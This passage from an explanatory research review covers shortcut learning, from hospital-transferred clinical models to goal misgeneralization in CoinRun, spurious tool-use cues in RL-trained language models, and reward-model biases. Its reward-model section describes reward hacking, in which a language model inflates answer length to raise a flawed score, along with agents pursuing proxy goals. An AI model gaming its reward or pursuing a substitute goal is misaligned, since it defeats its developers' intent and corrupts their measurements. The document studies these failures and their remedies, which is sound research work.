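These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each model's features by its performance at the other hospital. A developer without that hospital's data would have chosen them by performance at their own hospital. For the models trained at NYU Langone, this would have reduced concordance at Columbia from 0.809 to 0.782, still higher than that of the best risk score. A more serious limitation is that both hospital systems are in New York City, where they may share patients and clinical practices.

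The team also compared models with and without each group of features. Adding diagnoses raised concordance by a median of 6 percentage points at both the home and the new hospital, while no other group added more than about 1 point. Adding laboratory results and vital signs made most models worse at the new hospital. High cholesterol contributes to heart disease whether it is recorded as a test result or a diagnosis, so whether a feature is a cause can't explain the difference. Puli suggests that a diagnosis summarizes many measurements over time, whereas the pattern of missing tests depends on the hospital.

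### What a drop in accuracy means

The thesis also offers a better way to measure how much performance a model loses when it moves to a new hospital. Puli's T-gap compares the transferred model with one trained at the new hospital, testing both on the same patients. The usual comparison, between the model's performance at its original hospital and at the new one, can mislead because the new patients may be harder to predict. One DeepCat model's performance differed by 0.11 between the two hospitals, but its T-gap was only 0.02.

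The same calculation for the pneumonia detectors compares each model with one trained at the new site. The AUC of the Mount Sinai model fell by 0.085 at the NIH, but it was only 0.033 lower there than that of a model trained at the NIH. The AUC of the NIH model fell by just 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 lower there than that of the local model. The drop in AUC therefore overstates how much worse the Mount Sinai model was than a local one, and understates it for the NIH model. Indiana had too few pneumonia cases to train a useful local model for comparison.

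Even a large T-gap doesn't identify a shortcut, since the local model may have had more training data or learned local labeling rules. Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

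Good performance can hide a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on images with some regions masked. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in glaucoma detection, though other analyses suggested that the glaucoma network did depend on irrelevant regions.

### How common the failures are

Case reports can't give a failure rate, because researchers tend to study systems in which they suspect a problem. Zech and colleagues found significantly worse performance at a new site in three of five comparisons. But the comparisons involved only three hospital systems, and the two exceptions both relied on the 39 cases in Indiana.

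How common shortcuts are probably depends on who assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative scans. It found them in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

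### Whether a causal model would have done better

None of these studies compared its models with a predictor restricted to causes. For images, that comparison would make little sense, because the visible signs of disease are effects and such a predictor would have to ignore them. A causal method for images must instead keep the effects of the disease and discard features that reflect which hospital took the scan. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one such method for chest X-rays, which uses a causal graph to adjust for confounders. To test it fairly, researchers would train it and ERM on the same scans and compare them at hospitals that contributed no training data.

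The heart-disease study comes closer to testing causal features, since doctors often choose the inputs to risk scores for their known role in the disease. The scores had lower concordance at both hospitals. But other researchers had fitted them to different patients using simpler models, so the choice of features alone may not explain the difference.

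## Language models, reward models and agents

A pneumonia detector that relies on a metal token makes wrong predictions at a new hospital. A system trained to act can also pursue the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal only during training. Preventing this is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If the intended goal and a substitute earn the same reward in every training situation, then, as with complete correlation, neither the reward nor a test on similar situations can show which goal the system has learned.

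### CoinRun

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a system's behavior to earn more reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end.

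This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes it from a failure of capability, such as dying or getting stuck. It also reports that goal misgeneralization became less common as the training levels became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and finds that the agent then learned to collect coins anywhere. Even this small variation separated the goal of collecting the coin from that of running to the end, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

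A developer who doesn't think of moving the coin has only the ambiguous levels to train on. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *CoinRun* with ACE, the method that trains predictors to disagree on unlabeled data. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without reward. ACE used the saved images to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. The researchers then trained one agent to maximize the average of the two. For a second agent, a person looked at a typical image for each candidate and chose the correct reward, and the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of that reward.

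| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Keeps moving right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard RL agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that only moves right gets it almost as often as the standard agent, which succeeds in 59 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues, who developed ACE, say that it beats the move-right baseline by more than four times as much as the standard agent does. ACE scored 12.6 percentage points higher than the standard agent but still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Some of the gain may come from practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't have. But the developers also show the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall,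 which practice at avoiding obstacles wouldn't explain.

### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

Language models also work as agents when they call tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps.

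The researchers added a cue to every factual question that was irrelevant to whether the model needed to search. The cue was a line resembling a web-index reference, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction about how to format the final answer. They trained a separate model for each cue, then measured how often it searched when given mathematics problems with and without the cue. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K provided problems the models hadn't trained on.

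| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Before this training, the model searched on at most 0.4 percent of the problems, with or without a cue.

Checking final answers can miss the fault, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. On GSM8K, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. The answer-format instruction lowered it more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent, whereas a model trained without cues scored 89.2 percent with or without the instruction.

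Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems. They hardly increased Python calls on factual questions beyond the differences already present in models trained without cues. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a cue can trigger a tool only after the model has learned to use it well. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45 and 50 percent.

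When the researchers attached the code cues to the factual questions, however, the model learned to search well, but the cues raised its searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. Competence is apparently not enough, and the cue also has to suggest the tool. This resembles the effect of availability, since a pretrained model presumably already associates a web-index line with searching. The evidence for competence is weaker because it comes from two tasks that differ in many other ways, with one training run per condition.

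The shortcut also appeared when the correlation was incomplete. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-format instruction appeared with factual questions instead of mathematics. Its effect on DeepMath searches was 21.7 points at 100 percent, 12.1 at 90 percent, 11.7 at 80 percent and zero at 70 percent. This suggests a threshold, but the test covered only one cue and one small training set.

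To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. A correct answer ordinarily earns a reward of 1 even if the agent searched needlessly, but with the penalty, two needless searches reduce that to 0. The cues then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, with no consistent loss of accuracy. But the reported results with the penalty cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether it also discouraged searches that factual questions needed.

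### Does rewarding only the answer favor shortcuts?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that such failures follow from rewarding only final answers. Let C be the reasoning that leads to the right answer, S a shortcut, and R the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their key assumption is that, in training, R is independent of C given S, so knowing C does not help predict R once S is known. They also assume that S is much easier to learn than C. They conclude that training favors an internal representation that is based on S and contains no information about C beyond what S provides.

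The independence assumption is far stronger than the claim that the shortcut predicts well. It requires the intended feature to add no information about a binary label once the shortcut is known.

| Training data (balanced labels) | Information the intended feature adds |
|---|---|
| Shortcut and intended feature always agree | 0 bits |
| Intended feature always right, shortcut wrong 1% of the time | 0.08 bits |
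| Intended feature always right, shortcut wrong 10% of the time | 0.47 bits |
| Colored MNIST (shape right 75%, color right 85%) | 0.10 bits |

Even in Colored MNIST, where the most accurate rule ignores shape, shape affects how confident a good predictor should be. The assumption that the intended feature is redundant once the shortcut is known holds exactly under complete correlation. But the shortcut is then also redundant once the intended feature is known, so the assumption can't explain why a model would learn to use one rather than the other.

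The theorem's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn. Chen and colleagues define ease by the number of examples needed to learn a feature from random starting weights, whereas reward training starts from a pretrained language model. They also assert that training favors the easier feature, without deriving this from the training dynamics. The experiments on gradient starvation and simplicity bias make this plausible in many settings. The last step of the theorem is true by definition, because anything computed from S alone can't contain more information about C than S does.

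The theorem covers approximate redundancy but doesn't give the number of counterexamples needed to prevent the shortcut. Yang and colleagues' model learned a cue that was right only 80 percent of the time, so a shortcut can form without redundancy. But Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers often found the true rule when a tenth of the examples contradicted the shortcut, even though the shortcut was still highly predictive.

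Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on what more data can achieve. If the shortcut works for a fraction η of the kinds of problem the model will meet, and its expected loss on the rest is at least δ, then

loss on new problems ≥ (1 − η) × δ

If a model relies only on a shortcut that works on 70 percent of problems and is wrong half the time on the rest, its error rate is at least 15 percent, however many training examples it sees. But this assumes that the model still relies only on the shortcut after training on the extra data. Examples that contradict the shortcut could change that, so the result supports using more varied data but is only weak evidence against using larger data sets.

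Their proposed remedy is process supervision, which rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the answer. A shortcut that guesses the answer usually can't produce a valid derivation. To test this, they had a language model rewrite 472 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, to use altered rules. If addition comes before multiplication, for instance, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The last column of the table shows accuracy under the altered rules divided by standard accuracy.

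| Model | Reward for | Standard rules | Altered rules | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answers | 68.0% | 38.1% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steps | 69.9% | 58.7% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers | 79.2% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steps | 81.1% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Answers | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Steps | 47.8% | 36.8% | 77% |

These are large gains for process supervision, but they don't test the key assumption. The "shortcut" is the habit of applying the usual rules, and a model that knows the usual order of operations still has to reason through the problem. The habit also presumably comes from pretraining, so rewarding answers may have left it in place without creating it. Testing the same models before reward training would help to show which happened.

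Step-by-step checks can have their own shortcuts. Chen and colleagues accept this but argue that the checks still help if the checker's weaknesses differ from those of the model it checks. Ensembles have to meet much the same independence condition.

### Length and style in reward models

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of an essay. For such tasks, developers often train a reward model, which scores answers, on pairs in which a person has marked the better one. If the two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

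1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

The developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores.

Preferred answers may tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, and the reward model can learn to score those properties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reward models often favor longer answers even when they are no more helpful. A small bias like this matters more in a reward model than in a classifier, because the language model is trained to do whatever raises the score. Suppose the score is quality plus 0.2 times length, with both measured in standard deviations and independent of each other. Over ordinary answers, this score has a correlation of 0.98 with quality. Yet a language model can gain a full point by making its answers five standard deviations longer without improving them. Exploiting errors in the reward like this is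 called reward hacking.

Length is a shortcut in the strict sense when people prefer accurate answers and accurate answers tend to be longer. But if people choose some answers because they are long, length is a cause of the label the reward model predicts, and a causal predictor would keep it. The developers' complaint is then about the label, which measures something other than quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method for training reward models to judge answers by the attributes that determine their quality. A language model lists these attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. Crome then trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

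A rewrite can also change other things, since a more complete answer is often longer. Crome therefore presents the same two answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them as a tie. Both answers are now irrelevant, so length and style shouldn't decide between them. The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a list of shortcuts. However, a flexible model could still learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. The method depends on the language model listing the right attributes.

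The alternative is to combine several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that training a language model to satisfy one reward model didn't necessarily raise its score from another trained on the same data, so the data left the reward underspecified. Ensembles reduced the problem, and those whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because some errors were similar in all the members.

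Shared errors limit how much an ensemble of reward models can help, as they do for ensembles of classifiers. If five reward models have independent errors with variance 1, the error of their average has variance 0.2. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Using the lowest score instead of the average helps only when at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and models trained on the same preferences are likely to share a length bias.

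Later work has looked for reward model ensembles that use less computation or have more varied members. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach attaches several final layers to a shared network, but a comparison found that ensembles were more effective against reward hacking when their members also differed in small sets of weights added inside the network. Other researchers average the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. None of these methods reduces the bias in the preference data.

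### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, style or other shortcut features to the training data, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. Moya and colleagues study it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarizes the two ways preference training comes to rely on shortcuts. If preferred answers are longer on average, the model begins to favor length from the first training step. For example, if they are on average 1 unit better and 0.3 units longer, the weight on length starts growing 30 percent as fast as the weight on quality. The model can also credit length for some of the effect of quality if the differences in length and quality are correlated. More data of the same kind changes neither the average difference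 in length nor the correlation. In the original tie-training experiments, a small neural network's accuracy when the shortcuts reversed stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

The theory assumes that training changes a fixed set of feature weights only slightly. Not every data set must lead a model to rely on length. With unlimited data, the weight on length would fall to zero if people's choices followed the formula above with quality alone as the score and the model was free to fit that formula.

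Let m be the model's margin for one answer over the other. Because either answer is equally likely to be the winner, the expected loss on a tie is

½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m)

The loss is 0.69 when m = 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so training pushes the model toward scoring the two answers equally. Because the answers are equally good, the model can do this only by relying less on the features that differ between them. Nobody has to name those features, as long as the answers in some tied pairs differ in them.

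A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest margins. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks, recommending hotels and preferring safe answers to unsafe ones when the answers contained different numbers of emojis. When the shortcuts were reversed at test time, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1 percent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 percent with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, it was 68.4 and 59.3 percent. Some of the researchers had also helped introduce tie training. They knew which features to vary, so the results don't show how well the method works on ordinary preference data.

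*Style-Debiased DPO* goes further and marks the answer without the favored style as the winner of every tie. If 80 percent of the pairs are ordinary preferences and 20 percent are ties, each tie counts four times as much as an ordinary pair, which cancels the average difference in style at the start of training. But the method requires knowing which style to oppose, and it doesn't remove the correlation between style and quality.

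Tie training also can't correct raters' biases, though it can remove a preference for polish that the labels don't justify. Suppose a rater overvalues polish and judges a polished, slightly worse answer equal to a plain, better one. A model that becomes indifferent between them has learned the rater's trade-off.

### Causal confusion and scale

Some researchers doubt that training larger models on more text will solve these problems. They point to causal confusion, in which a model treats a correlate as a cause. The danger is greatest when a model trained to predict is used to make decisions.

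Suppose 20 percent of the complaints a company receives are serious and the rest are minor. Customers with serious complaints get a written apology 90 percent of the time and cancel 50 percent of the time. For minor complaints, the figures are 10 and 5 percent. The apology has no effect on cancellations, yet 36 percent of customers who get one cancel, compared with 6 percent of the others. A model without data on how serious each complaint was can predict cancellations better by using apologies. But if it used the same correlation to decide whether to apologize, it would wrongly treat apologies as a cause of cancellations.

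More data doesn't necessarily help. At another company, where 60 percent of complaints are serious, 47 percent of customers who get an apology cancel. A model trained on equal numbers of complaints from both companies would predict 44 percent, which is wrong for each. To be right for both, it would need information about which company each complaint came from. A language model may have an advantage here, because the surrounding text often reveals the source.

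The main reply is that text teaches causal facts directly. It contains scientific papers, explanations of why correlation isn't causation, and accounts of what happened when people intervened. A model that predicts such text well has to learn something about causes, much as people learn most of their science from reading. It is unclear whether the model uses this knowledge when it acts. Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded only for answers often restated an altered rule correctly but then calculated with the usual one. So a model may be able to state a fact without using it, at least among models of the size they tested.

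Others reply that interaction will correct the errors, because a model that acts on a false cause will see its action fail. Experiments with agents suggest that interaction corrects a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training and the failure lowers the reward. In Armstrong and colleagues' version of CoinRun, the agent trained by acting for 200 million steps and never learned that the coin mattered, because running to the end never failed. RL taught Yang and colleagues' model to make needless searches, because they seldom lowered its reward. Spreading the coins out and penalizing needless searches both met these conditions.

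Fine-tuning might also correct a pretrained model with little training if the model has already learned the right features and only weights them badly, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' work on retraining the last layer. Chen and colleagues' evidence on this point is mixed. In a test where familiar symbols stood for different operations, simple classifiers could recover the true operation from the deeper layers of the models rewarded for steps, but not from any layer of the models rewarded for answers. The researchers ran this analysis only once per model.

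There is little direct evidence on how model size affects reliance on shortcuts. Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between standard and altered rules was 29.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 35.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models may get better at memorizing shortcuts. But the larger model was also more accurate under the altered rules, and both models kept about the same share of their standard accuracy, so by that measure size made little difference. With rewards for steps, the larger model kept a larger share.

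Some sources also claim that scale helps. *Game2Player* (2026) cites a paper by Yue and others whose title states that scaling up behavior cloning, which trains an agent to imitate recorded play, improves causal reasoning. Readers commenting on Player2's blog credit work on a game-playing agent with a similar finding, though one asks how the researchers defined their causality score. The definition matters because an agent can look less confused just by predicting better on familiar games. The language models in these experiments have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may differ in models with more than 100 billion.
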